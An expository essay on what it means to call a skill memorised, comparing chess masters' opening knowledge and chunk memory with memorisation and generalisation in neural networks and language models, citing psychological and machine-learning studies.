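# Memorisation in chess players and neural networks, and what it means to call a skill memorised

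## What does it mean to say that a skill is memorised?

Memorising means keeping information about particular examples met in learning, such as a poem, a telephone number or the moves of a famous chess game. It is usually contrasted with generalising, which means doing well on cases that were not among the examples. Researchers apply both words to people and to neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and today's strongest chess engines. Critics often say that when these programs answer a hard question, they have only memorised the answer. Chess players also memorise on a large scale, yet hardly anyone concludes that they do not understand chess, so the game is useful for examining what the criticism means.

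In the third game of the 2026 world championship match in Geneva, the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, played his first moves almost instantly while the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, sat and thought. "I think until move 15 he knew everything," Sindarov said afterwards, as reported in The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026). Gukesh credited the team that had prepared the line, and said he also knew some of the plans for the kind of position it led to. This is roughly what chess people mean when they deny that preparation is mere memory work. According to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026), a player has to understand why the prepared moves are good.

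Commentators have responded differently to machines. In August 2025 two chatbots, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, met in the final of an exhibition tournament and began with ten moves each of a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence. On move 11 o3 advanced a pawn and exposed its queen to attack, and on move 12 it left the queen to be taken. Four moves later Grok 4 lost its own queen to a simple knight fork. In *LLM chess*, the grandmaster McShane (2025) wrote that the opening in such games often makes sense, "presumably because it is regurgitated". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown*, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, compared Grok to the man at a club tournament who "has learnt theory and literally knows nothing else".

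Carlsen's joke works because there are people like that. Gukesh's moves also came from memory, so the complaint must be about more than the use of memory.

### Some chess vocabulary

Players divide a game into the opening, in which both sides bring out their pieces; the middlegame, in which most of the fighting happens; and the endgame, when few pieces remain. The boundaries are loose: the "Berlin Endgame", which occurred in the first game of the Geneva match, begins when the queens leave the board on move 8, and Defector notes that it is really a middlegame without queens. Every ordinary game starts from the same position, so players have built up opening theory, a published catalogue of known first moves and their evaluations, which professionals supplement with private files. A "move" in chess usually means a turn by each side, so researchers who need to be exact count plies, which are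 turns by one player, and fifteen moves make thirty plies.

An Elo rating measures playing strength. A player's expected score in a game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half, depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. Under the regulations of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), a player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of 0.92.

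Chess960 is chess with the back-rank pieces shuffled at the start. FIDE's *Guidelines II. Chess960 Rules* require the king to be between the two rooks and the bishops to be on squares of opposite colour, with Black's pieces mirroring White's. There are four possible squares for each bishop, then six for the queen and ten ways to place the knights. The rooks and king can then be arranged in only one way, so there are 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions. Apart from some adjustments to castling, the game proceeds as usual. Most memorised openings become useless, but knowledge of tactics and endgames remains useful. The format, also called Freestyle Chess, is now played in serious competition, and Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana reached the final of FIDE's world championship in February (FIDE, 2026).

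### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. The result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters. Suppose that the input is a chess position and the output is a probability for each possible move. The parameters start at random values. A training program feeds in a position from a master game, compares the network's probabilities with the move the master played, and works out a single number for the size of the error. It then computes, for every parameter, the slope of the error: whether a slightly higher value would make the error larger or smaller, and how steeply. Each parameter moves a small step downhill,

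new value = old value − step size × slope,

and the program goes on to further examples, often many millions of them.

Training on the position leaves only a slight change in the network, spread over parameters that other examples have also changed. A lookup table, by contrast, is a list that pairs each possible input with a stored answer and computes nothing else. Anyone can check whether a lookup table contains an entry by reading it, but finding out whether a network has stored a given answer takes experiments, which can be hard to interpret.

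A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it further to answer questions, and they train many recent models to write out their reasoning first. The training data includes chess in the form of text, such as books, forum posts and game records like "1 e4 c5 2 Nf3 d6". Millions of games are available online.

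Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything likely to be in the network's training data. A chess position can be new without being out-of-distribution. Chess has about 10<sup>43</sup> possible positions, so games soon reach one that nobody has had before, but it usually has a familiar pawn structure and pieces on natural squares. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested language models on familiar positions, new positions that still resemble normal chess, and out-of-distribution positions. The familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. To create the new ones, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the usual start and discarded any position already in the database. For the out-of-distribution ones, they scattered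 the kings and up to ten other pieces a side over random squares, which gives boards that a human game would almost never produce.

### Four meanings of "memorised"

Memorisation has no agreed definition. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the technical literature and found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions, with many papers using "memorisation" simply to mean learning. Arguments about chess and about machines mostly rely on four meanings.

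The narrowest sense is (a) *exact reproduction*, which means storing an item and giving it back unchanged. A chess player does this when they answer the third move of the Ruy Lopez with the Berlin Defence because they remember that reply from their opening file. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "memorisation" for this case, the near-exact retrieval of a text seen before, which tends to fail once the wording changes much. Several formal measures of machine memorisation refine the same idea. However, a perfect copy does not prove that the original was stored. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied passages that language models could continue word for word. Some were texts that occur many times in the training data, such as software licences. Others were sequences such as a list of numbers counting upwards,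 which a model can complete from the pattern even if it has never seen that list. Similarly, a chess player can deliver the standard checkmate with two rooks, matching an old game move for move, without having seen that game.

A player may also (b) *recognise a pattern and apply the response tied to it*. When Black has castled and White's bishop can capture the pawn on h7 with check, an experienced player thinks at once of a well-known sacrifice: bishop takes pawn, knight to g5 with check, queen to h5. The player recognises the arrangement around the king, though the position as a whole may be new. Psychologists use the word "chunk" for a group of pieces that a player stores and recognises as one unit. Knowing the sacrifice helps in many positions, whereas knowing the next move of an opening line helps in only one. But the sacrifice may fail if a detail differs. If Black can bring a knight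 to f6 or a bishop to f5 in time to guard h7, White may have lost a bishop without getting enough in return.

Language models make the same kind of mistake. According to the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, when researchers make a famous brainteaser much simpler, models often still give the answer pattern that belongs to the original. *League of LLMs* (2025) reports errors of this type in 22 of 280 responses. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1 treated an infinite series as if it factorised like the Riemann zeta function, which it did not. The count is not an estimate of how often models work like this, because it leaves out cases where the stored response happens to fit. In those cases the answer is right, and the text doesn't show how the model reached it.

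Then there is (c) *applying a stored method to new values*. Endgame books teach a rule for a lone king chasing a pawn: the king catches the pawn if it can step inside an imaginary square whose side runs from the pawn to the far edge of the board. With a white pawn on a4, the black king on f5 and White's king too far away to matter, the square stretches from the a-file to the e-file. If Black is to move, the king steps on to the e-file and arrives in time. If White is to move, the pawn advances, the square shrinks to the d-file, and the king is one step short. The player has learned the rule by heart but works out the answer for each position. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a hypothetical example from arithmetic, in which a model's training data included the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" The model might answer correctly by recalling a stored string of 31 digits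 or by multiplying. Because people expect a language model to do simple sums, the paper's definition tries to separate what the model kept of that example from its general ability.

Finally, people call a skill memorised when it (d) *works only on material similar to what it was learned from*. Carlsen's club player is the chess example. This meaning concerns only results, whatever process produces them. Pleiss and colleagues adopt a version of it, following the AI researcher François Chollet. They count accuracy on familiar material as memorisation and accuracy on out-of-distribution material as generalisation.

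These often occur separately. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper recites entries from the times table and follows a procedure learned at school, but has very likely never stored the answer, 4,042. Gukesh reproduced his opening exactly, but he can plainly also play well in positions his file does not cover. Conversely, a player may know no opening line by heart and still play badly outside one type of position, because all of that player's habits were formed there. There is some evidence that the different kinds share machinery in networks. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorised wrong answers planted in their training data. Storing those answers did not replace a general method in these models, which still did well on new cases. The parts of the network that handled new cases appeared to be a subset of the parts involved in producing the memorised errors.

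### The argument from memorisation

The reasoning behind "it only memorised the answers" usually goes like this:

1. The system met this material in learning.
2. Its success on the material is therefore recall.
3. Recall is not understanding or reasoning.
4. So the system does not understand the material, or reason about it.

Serious researchers hold versions of this view. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati regards language models as "universal approximate retrievers". *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) cites several studies in which models seemed to recite solution templates and did much worse after small changes to a problem.

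Step 1 is a factual claim, though often hard to check, because the training data of the largest models are mostly not public. It is also ambiguous, since "this material" can mean this exact item or items of this kind, and the difference matters. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type and another that has seen 10,000. The fourth problem may still require reasoning, while the 10,001st may need little more than what they call "muscle memory". Neither model has seen the test question itself. If one had, the test would have a more serious flaw, because the model could just copy the answer.

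Experiments can also test step 2, and most of the research effort goes into this. Prior exposure is not enough to establish it, because a student who once saw a proof in class may reproduce it from memory or may derive it again. The standard method is to change the material and test whether the person or model still succeeds. *MemoReason* (2026) did this with reasoning questions about documents, comparing versions set in the real world with fictitious ones. Models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions, but the study found that directly recalling facts in place of reasoning was not the main source of the gap. Familiar material can make reasoning easier without supplying the answer, so a drop in score is weaker evidence for step 2 than it seems. The definition used by Pleiss and colleagues doesn't help either, because it assumes that success on familiar material comes mainly from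 retrieval, which is what has to be shown.

Step 3 is conceptual. An experiment may show how a system arrived at an answer, but people still have to decide whether arriving that way counts as understanding. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and when to stop depend on the results so far. Exact reproduction is therefore not reasoning by definition. They use "comprehension" for learned associations that survive rewording, so by their definitions a system could comprehend a question without reasoning about it. Other definitions would classify these cases differently, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* attributes much of the disagreement over whether models reason to differences in what each side means by the word.

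The four meanings also matter here because the argument is most persuasive when "recall" changes meaning partway through unnoticed. If "recall" means exact reproduction, step 3 is plausible, but step 2 covers only successes in which the system reproduced a stored answer. If "recall" includes stored methods, step 2 covers much more, including most of what people learn at school, but step 3 becomes hard to believe. For example, chess teachers would ordinarily say that a player who correctly applies the rule of the square to a position they have never seen before understands the endgame.

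Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps either. If a success was recall, and recall is not understanding, then the success is not evidence of understanding, but understanding may still be present. Gukesh's fifteen prepared moves, taken alone, are evidence of almost nothing about how well he understands chess. The evidence for that comes from his other games and from the rest of this one, where he had to judge how dangerous Sindarov's counterplay was and find a way to contain it. Likewise, the evidence against o3 comes from moves 11 and 12, and it covers only one model in one game in the summer of 2025.

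## How much do chess masters know by heart?

Gukesh's preparation in Geneva ran to about 30 ply. Most tournament players run out of known moves much sooner. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) measured when players left opening theory in 76,562 games from 2008. Masters followed theory for 18 ply on average, or nine moves by each player.

The two psychologists call knowledge monochrestic, or single-use, when it applies to only one situation. Their main example is the next move in a known opening line, and players usually learn this kind of knowledge by rote. Polychrestic, or multi-use, knowledge applies to many situations, sometimes with adjustments, and includes strategic principles and tactical motifs like the bishop sacrifice on h7. Memorising an opening line here means being able to reproduce it exactly, while memorising a pattern means being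 able to recognise it. Researchers have estimated how much of each kind of knowledge players have, but both estimates depend heavily on assumptions.

### Where players leave opening theory

Chassy and Gobet took games from the database of Fritz 12, a commercial chess program, and kept those in which both players were rated between 1600 and 2399. Fritz also contains a tree of the significant opening moves that people have played or analysed. For each game, the program found the first move outside the tree, and the researchers credited the player who made it with knowing all the moves before it. If a game starts 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 a4, and 3 a4 is not in the tree, White scores 4 ply.

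Class B players, rated 1600 to 1799, stayed in theory for 14.26 ply on average. The average rose to 15.58 for class A (1800 to 1999), 16.71 for candidate masters (2000 to 2199) and 18.01 for masters (2200 to 2399). The spread is fairly small, at about one and a quarter ply per 200 rating points. The games lasted 79 ply on average, so theory covered roughly a fifth of a game.

These depths could be too high or too low. Book moves are usually sensible, so a player may find one without having learned it. Chassy and Gobet answer that somebody choosing at random among the moves a master might consider would follow theory for 18 ply only about four times in 100,000. That rules out luck as the explanation for the whole sequence, but a master who had learned 14 ply could still find the next few moves by general understanding. On the other hand, some players leave theory on purpose to play a new move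 they have prepared, and they may know the older continuations much more deeply. The method also doesn't score the opponent, who might have known another ten moves. The sample stops at a rating of 2399, so it excludes players of Gukesh's class.

### From 18 ply to 100,000 moves

A player who knows theory to a depth of 18 ply has to know far more than 18 moves, because the opponent can choose between lines. In their main model, Chassy and Gobet assume that the player has prepared exactly one move for each position, the opponent always has *n* moves worth preparing for, and every line goes equally deep.

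Take a master playing White, and let *n* be 3. White has one first move prepared. Black has three replies, and White needs an answer to each, which makes three more moves. Each answer again allows three replies, so there are nine Black moves at ply 4 and nine White answers at ply 5. The number triples every second ply and reaches 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 at ply 18. Adding up all the levels gives

1 + 2 × (3 + 3<sup>2</sup> + … + 3<sup>8</sup>) + 3<sup>9</sup> = 39,364.

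When the master plays Black, the opponent chooses first, so there are three moves at ply 1, three answers at ply 2, nine moves at ply 3, and so on:

2 × (3 + 3<sup>2</sup> + … + 3<sup>9</sup>) = 59,046.

The sum is 98,410, the source of the well-known figure of 100,000 memorised opening moves. It includes the opponent's moves, and only about 39,000 are the master's own prepared moves.

If the master prepares for two replies at each turn instead of three (*n* = 2), the same formulas give 1,533 moves as White and 2,044 as Black. The total, 3,577, is lower by a factor of 27. With *n* = 2.5 the total would be about 21,600, and with *n* = 4 it would be more than 1.1 million.

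| Level | Mean depth (ply) | Total moves, *n* = 2 | Total moves, *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class B | 14.26 | 889 | 10,930 |
| Class A | 15.58 | 1,785 | 32,800 |
| Candidate master | 16.71 | 2,553 | 59,044 |
| Master | 18.01 | 3,577 | 98,410 |

(For class A with *n* = 2 the paper prints 2,297, but its own formula gives 1,785. The calculation also rounds the depths to whole ply, which is partly why class A seems to know three times as much as class B.)

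Chassy and Gobet did not measure *n*. They took a value of 2 from earlier work that combined data on master games with information theory, then raised it to 3 because computers have shown that many moves once thought unplayable are playable. This is a good reason to use a value above 2, but not 3 in particular. They also say that real opening trees are uneven, with many choices in the first few moves and often only one later, and that players study sharp lines much further than quiet ones. They hope that these errors roughly cancel. They treat 3,577 as a lower bound. Their upper bound, about a million, assumes that the master has also prepared two moves of their own in every position.

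Chassy and Gobet check the plausibility of their opening estimate against an earlier experiment, in which two strong masters judged whether positions came from their own games and were right 97.2% and 89.1% of the time. A database held 403 games by one of them and 423 by the other. At 80 ply a game, this suggests that each had memorised about 30,000 ply of their own play. The opening estimate is about three times as large, which Chassy and Gobet find believable. The check is weak because recognising a position as one's own is easier than producing the next move, and because someone who remembers 30,000 ply of old games might know 10,000 opening moves or 200,000.

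An older estimate by the psychologist Charness is lower, at about 1,200 sequences of 20 ply, or 24,000 moves. It is based on a five-volume encyclopedia of openings and assumes that grandmasters know three or four systems with each colour. Chassy and Gobet object that this covers only the main lines, and that computers have since increased the pressure to memorise details. However, multiplying 1,200 by 20 also overcounts, because many sequences share their first moves. It seems safe to say that a master knows thousands of opening moves, and probably tens of thousands. The figure of 100,000 is possible, but it results mostly from the choice of *n*.

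Chassy and Gobet describe opening theory as the compressed result of decades of other people's analysis, and say that masters hold it "undoubtedly with understanding". Game records can't confirm that masters understand it, since a move looks the same whether or not the player knows the reason for it.

### Rebuilding a position after five seconds

Masters' memory of positions after the opening is harder to measure. Most of the evidence comes from a test made famous by Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, while players below master level did much worse.

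Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with three people: a master, a class A player and a beginner. On middlegame positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after the first look, the class A player eight and the beginner four. The researchers then scattered the pieces of real positions at random over the board. The master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory than other people. (The master's 16 is well below de Groot's 23 or 24, probably because some of these positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine new positions without that problem, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%.)

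The master recognised four of those nine positions, each within a second, and recalled 83% of the pieces in them, compared with 79% in the other five. The comparison is rough with so few boards, but it suggests that the useful memories were of something smaller than whole games.

Chase and Simon used the timing of the reconstruction to identify chunks. Players put down several pieces in quick succession, paused, and put down several more. In a separate task, they copied a position that stayed in view, and the pieces they placed after a single glance were seldom more than two seconds apart. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between two chunks. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend each other, stand next to each other, or share a colour or type. There were not many more of these connections between pieces on either side of a long pause than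 chance would produce. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 involved pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour, which are all very common in ordinary games.

Their explanation is that everyone's short-term memory holds only a few items, but an item can be a label for a chunk in long-term memory. A beginner may use one item to remember a white pawn on g2, while a master uses one to remember the five pieces of the usual castled position, with the king on g1, the rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2.

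If masters recalled more pieces only because their chunks were larger, players of all levels should recall about the same number of chunks. The master's early chunks were larger, with 3.8 pieces in the first one against the beginner's 2.4, but the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per middlegame position against 5.3. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon later attributed this to the use of physical pieces. A hand holds only about half a dozen chess pieces, so a player had to stop in the middle of a large chunk to pick up more, and the two-second rule then split the chunk in two. When they ran the test on a computer screen, players usually recalled three or four chunks, and masters' largest chunks averaged more than 14 pieces.

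### Where 50,000 and 300,000 chunks come from

Nobody can count the chunks in a master's memory directly, so researchers have written programs that recall positions using chunks and asked how many chunks a program would need to match a master.

Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote the first of these programs, MAPP, in the early 1970s to simulate how players remember chess positions. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, MAPP went from one conspicuous piece to the next and tried to recognise the cluster around each as a familiar chunk. It stored labels for up to seven chunks and used them to rebuild the board. The program recalled about as many pieces as a class A player. Simon and Gilmartin estimated that a master would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, and later writers usually give the figure as 50,000.

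Another psychologist, Dennis Holding, thought this was far too many. He argued that players would need far fewer chunks if a single one could stand for a castled king of either colour and on either wing. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested the idea by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Reversing left and right preserves every attack and defence and, apart from its effect on castling, does not change who stands better. But masters recalled 77% of the pieces when left and right were as usual and 63% when they were reversed. Exchanging White's set-up with Black's made little difference. Averaged over all the players, left-right reversal lowered recall by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 11.4 in a simulation whose chunks recorded exact squares.

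A master therefore seems to store a castled king on one wing and its mirror image on the other as separate items. This looks like memory for particular arrangements rather than a general idea of a safe king, and it led Gobet and Simon to conclude that an estimate of 50,000 chunks was not excessive. They add that many different chunks may still prompt the same general response, such as an attack on the king, and that a recall test would not show this.

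Small chunks alone could not explain how masters recall several boards shown one after another, or why an unrelated task in between barely disturbs their recall. Gobet and Simon proposed that the chunks a player meets most often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary, and it usually describes a type of position that arises 10 or 15 moves into a familiar opening. One template from their simulations has a core of 13 pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4 and a black bishop on g7, and slots for details such as the squares of White's king and rook. In this theory, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, whereas forming a new chunk takes about eight seconds. Chassy and Gobet place templates between their two kinds of knowledge, because players build them by studying particular openings but can adapt them to the current game.

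CHREST is the program that implements template theory. In its learning phase it scans several thousand positions from master games, moving a simulated eye around the board and taking in the pieces within two squares of where it rests. It sorts each group of pieces through a branching network of tests, each of which checks one piece and its square, until it reaches a stored chunk. Suppose this chunk is a white king on g1 with pawns on f2 and g2. If the board also has a pawn on h2, the program can add it to the chunk. If the g-pawn is on g3 instead, the chunk doesn't fit, and the program grows a new branch ending in a new chunk. A chunk of at least five pieces becomes a template once more than three of the chunks below it in the network share some feature, such as a square or a type of piece. That feature becomes a slot in the template.

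For *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon grew CHREST networks of 500, 10,000 and 300,000 chunks. They chose these sizes so that the program's recall after five seconds would roughly match that of class A players, experts (rated about 2100) and masters. The often-quoted 300,000 is therefore the size at which CHREST performs something like a master, and Gobet and Simon say they have "no independent strong evidence" about how many chunks human masters have. Even the largest network recalled somewhat less than the human masters did.

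The 1996 simulations, which used up to 70,000 chunks, show why a more precise estimate is difficult. Recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each doubling of that number added the same amount to recall. A small error in the recall percentage therefore changes the estimated number of chunks by a large factor. The estimate of opening moves has a similar weakness, because a small change in *n* has a large effect over 18 ply.

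The evidence for the theory is stronger than the evidence for the total. Gobet and Simon fixed the three network sizes before comparing the program with 20 players at viewing times from one second to a minute, and the program reproduced most of the pattern in the players' recall. Masters, for example, recalled about as much after one second as experts did after ten, and the program also did best at short times with its largest network. Without template slots, the 300,000-chunk network placed 64.5% of the pieces after ten seconds, compared with 84% with them. The human masters scored between 85% and nearly 100%.

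The test positions were all new to CHREST, which had stored only fragments of other games, but it could rebuild most of a board by matching those fragments. On this task, then, a large store of memorised fragments lets the program generalise, at least to positions from the same kind of game. How far the same store helps in choosing a good move is a separate question.

### Why masters do slightly better on shuffled boards

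In Chase and Simon's experiment, skill made no difference on random boards, a result textbooks often repeat. But the experiment had only one player at each level, so it could easily have missed the small effect that chunk theory predicts. If 25 pieces land on random squares, a few familiar pairs and trios will appear by chance, such as two pawns side by side on their original squares. A player who knows more small patterns will recognise more of these. The advantage should be modest, because shuffling destroys most patterns and nearly all the large ones.

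*Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combines studies of this kind from chess, bridge, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts recalled shuffled material better than less skilled people in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was .41 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) across the 28 samples, with 903 participants in all, for which it could be calculated. The spread of results suggested that some small studies with weak effects had never been published. A standard correction, which adds estimated results for the missing studies, lowered the correlation to .29. Differences in expertise then statistically account for about 8% of the variation in recall, down from 17%.

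A correlation of .29 is still hard to explain under some rival theories. If experts remembered positions only through high-level descriptions ("an Italian opening with pressure on the white squares"), or by taking in the board as a whole, they should have no advantage on a board without such structure. Gobet and Simon argue that another theory predicts too large an advantage. It holds that experts have a mental grid of the 64 squares to which they can quickly attach any piece, which should let them remember random boards much better than they do.

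Small stored chunks fit the result well but may not fully explain it. In Gobet and Simon's 1996 experiment, players recalled groups of six or seven pieces from random boards, and some of these groups did not look like anything from a normal game. Gobet and Simon suggest that players sometimes make up a description on the spot, such as "three white pawns on a diagonal starting from a1". Skilled players may be better at making up such descriptions.

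### Are the chunks really stored beforehand?

That possibility is also a problem for how researchers identify chunks. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, tested 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. The second group can hardly have had any chess chunks in memory. Everyone saw each position several times and tried to rebuild it after each viewing. The researchers identified chunks by the usual two-second pauses and by a new method, which counts a group of pieces as a chunk if the person places them together on two separate attempts, with no other piece in between.

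The repetition method predicted recall better than the pause method. The chunks that the pause method found on one real position explained 15% of the variation in how much people recalled of another. Adding the chunks found by repetition raised this to 62%, and then dropping the pause measure made no significant difference.

The non-players' groups looked a lot like chess chunks. Two pieces that a non-player placed one after the other within a group had 2.66 connections on average, against 2.81 for the rated players, which is not a significant difference. Chase and Simon had taken the many connections within a chunk as a sign of stored chess knowledge, but anyone can see that two pieces are the same colour or stand side by side. The rated players did have about twice as many attacks and defences, which are connections that require knowing the rules.

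Among the rated players, playing strength correlated with the size of the largest chunk (.60), but not reliably with the number of chunks. This supports the part of the theory in which stronger players see larger units. It doesn't directly test the totals of 50,000 or 300,000, because Gong and colleagues counted the chunks people produced in one attempt at recall, not those in long-term memory. The study also included no masters and used only two real and two random positions at the five-second viewing time.

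Still, the non-players' results are a reason to suspect that the totals are too high. If people can group pieces on the spot by colour and closeness, some of what a master recalls in five seconds needs no stored chunk. CHREST can do this only to a limited extent, so it may need more chunks than a person to reach the same score.

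## Does a master's memory replace thinking?

Even an exact count of a master's chunks would not show how much the master's play depends on them. One way to find out is to take away some memorised material and see how well the player copes. Researchers have done this by giving players positions from openings they don't play. Chess960 does it on a larger scale by removing lines that players can reproduce exactly, whereas most of the other evidence concerns patterns they recognise.

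### Players outside their own openings

Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2022), in *Quantifying human performance in chess*, analysed over 120 million games and found that experts repeat the same openings while beginners try more. Two players with the same rating can therefore be familiar with quite different positions.

In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) tested players, from candidate masters to grandmasters, who specialised in one of two defences. The players recalled positions and solved chess problems. Some positions came from the player's own defence, some from the other one, and some were neutral, meaning it was hard to tell which opening they came from. Since the positions familiar to one group were unfamiliar to the other, the researchers could separate the effect of familiarity from the difficulty of the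 positions.

According to the summary in *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014), all but one of the players did best in their own opening. Outside it, they performed about one standard deviation worse, which is equivalent to 200 Elo points. Chassy and Gobet conclude that a grandmaster would perform only at master level outside their speciality. That conclusion extrapolates from test positions to whole games, and some of the gap may arise because players choose openings that suit them. Still, a loss of 200 Elo points is large enough to cut a player's expected score against former equals from half to about a quarter.

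A grandmaster who lost 200 rating points would still be far stronger than an average tournament player. If the average player is rated 1500, as Chassy and Gobet assume, a grandmaster rated 2500 leads by 1,000 points. With the lead cut to 800, the grandmaster would still have an expected score of 99% against the average player.

Those 800 points reflect memory as well as the ability to calculate, because the experiment separates only familiarity with a particular opening from everything else the player has. Much of the player's other knowledge applies across openings. An unfamiliar opening also leads to castled kings, pawn chains and ordinary endgames, and the bishop sacrifice on h7 can arise from several openings.

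### Chess without opening theory

People wanted to take rote learning out of chess long before computers. According to ChessBase's *Quantifying complexity in Chess960*, a Dutch enthusiast, Philip Julius van Zuylen, suggested placing the pieces at random as early as 1792. Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, proposed the present version, Chess960, in 1996 because he thought that too much opening preparation threatened the intellectual life of the game. Garry Kasparov, another former champion, likes the shuffled pieces because "you become an inventor again", and the grandmaster Peter Svidler looks forward to "dogfights from move one". ChessBase's *Champions Showdown* quotes them both and also reports the opposite view, that the search for perfect opening play is part of what makes chess a science and an art. These players object to how much of a game preparation takes up, without suggesting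 that well-prepared players don't understand chess.

If opening memory made up most of a top player's strength, Chess960 rankings should look very different from classical ones. The first Freestyle (Chess960) rating list, from June 2025, covers 578 players and uses more than a year of games with long time limits. As TarjeiJS (2025) reported in *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings*, Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Caruana took the first three places, in the same order as in classical chess. Gukesh was 26th, 21 places below his classical rank, but the leading players are close together. He had 2701 points and the player in fifth place had 2771, which gives that player an expected score of about 0.60 against him.

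The agreement between the two rankings at the top is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsen started on the list at 2830, and if the organisers took starting values from classical ratings, the rankings were bound to be similar at first. The games also came from only five events.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. Carlsen won FIDE's first official Freestyle championship in February, beating Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final, although FIDE (2026) notes that he won the decisive third game from a lost position. Sindarov, who later became Gukesh's challenger, finished last of the eight players (Chess Federation of Armenia, *GM Magnus Carlsen became World Champion*, 2026). Vincent Keymer and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then finished ahead of Carlsen at the Grenke festival in Karlsruhe (FIDE, *Vincent Keymer wins Freestyle Chess Open*). We can't learn much about the correlation between the two kinds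 of chess from the top places in these events, because the players competing for them are all among the best in the world. Their ratings barely differ, so a lucky win or two can change the order. The championship's games were also much faster than classical ones.

Games between players of very different strength would be more informative. *Correspondence Chess Ratings and Chess960* (2012), a blog post, looked at 488 games with rating gaps of up to about 1,050 points. The higher-rated player appeared to have some advantage, but the post gives no correlation, and correspondence players are generally allowed to consult a computer.

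So skill at ordinary chess probably carries over to a large extent, though these sources contain no reliable estimate of how much. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the same people are good at both games. Everybody might still be playing the opening much worse than usual, since that would not change the ranking.

One measure of the moves themselves is centipawn loss, which is how much worse a move is than a chess engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. In *Chess960 GOAT KO Stats*, a forum user, Ferdy, calculated it for the G.O.A.T. Challenge of 2024, an elite Freestyle event. Every player's average loss over the first ten moves was at most 18 centipawns, which is impressive for positions that nobody had prepared. But ten moves at 18 centipawns each add up to nearly two pawns, which can be enough to lose a game between grandmasters, and a player following good theory would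 lose much less. According to *The Best Starting Positions In Freestyle Chess*, an article on Chess.com, even strong grandmasters rarely find the best first move.

### Old moves on a new board

Players keep using their memory even when it becomes less reliable. In *The Memory Premium* (2025), the economists Salant, Spenkuch and Almog studied nearly 150,000 experienced players on the website Lichess as each played Chess960 for the first time. They counted a first move as "in memory" if the player had ever opened a standard game with it, and used chess engines to measure how good each available move was in the new position.

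Players chose a move from memory about four percentage points more often than an equally good move they had never played. This is a large effect, since the average move had about a 5% chance of being chosen. Going from the 5th to the 95th percentile of quality raised a move's chances by less, about 3.2 points. The preference for remembered moves was about twice as strong in inexperienced players as in experienced ones. It shrank with practice but levelled off at about 2.5 points after some 25 games.

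There is good evidence that memory itself causes at least part of the preference for remembered moves, and that players aren't only choosing moves that look natural in both kinds of chess. Salant and colleagues looked at players who already played Chess960 and then used a particular first move in standard chess for the first time. Immediately afterwards, those players became about 0.3 percentage points more likely to choose that move in Chess960. The increase is small, but it follows a single use, whereas the remembered moves in the main analysis had been played more than a hundred times on average.

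On average, players chose better moves when they took them from memory than when they didn't. Moves from memory tended to be worse only in the starting positions least like the standard one. Players relied on memory less when fewer pieces stood on their usual squares and old moves were less likely to work, but they seem not to have cut back enough.

### Recognition and search

A chess player can find a good move by recognising what kind of move suits the position or by searching through possible moves and replies. Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these makes a master better than other players.

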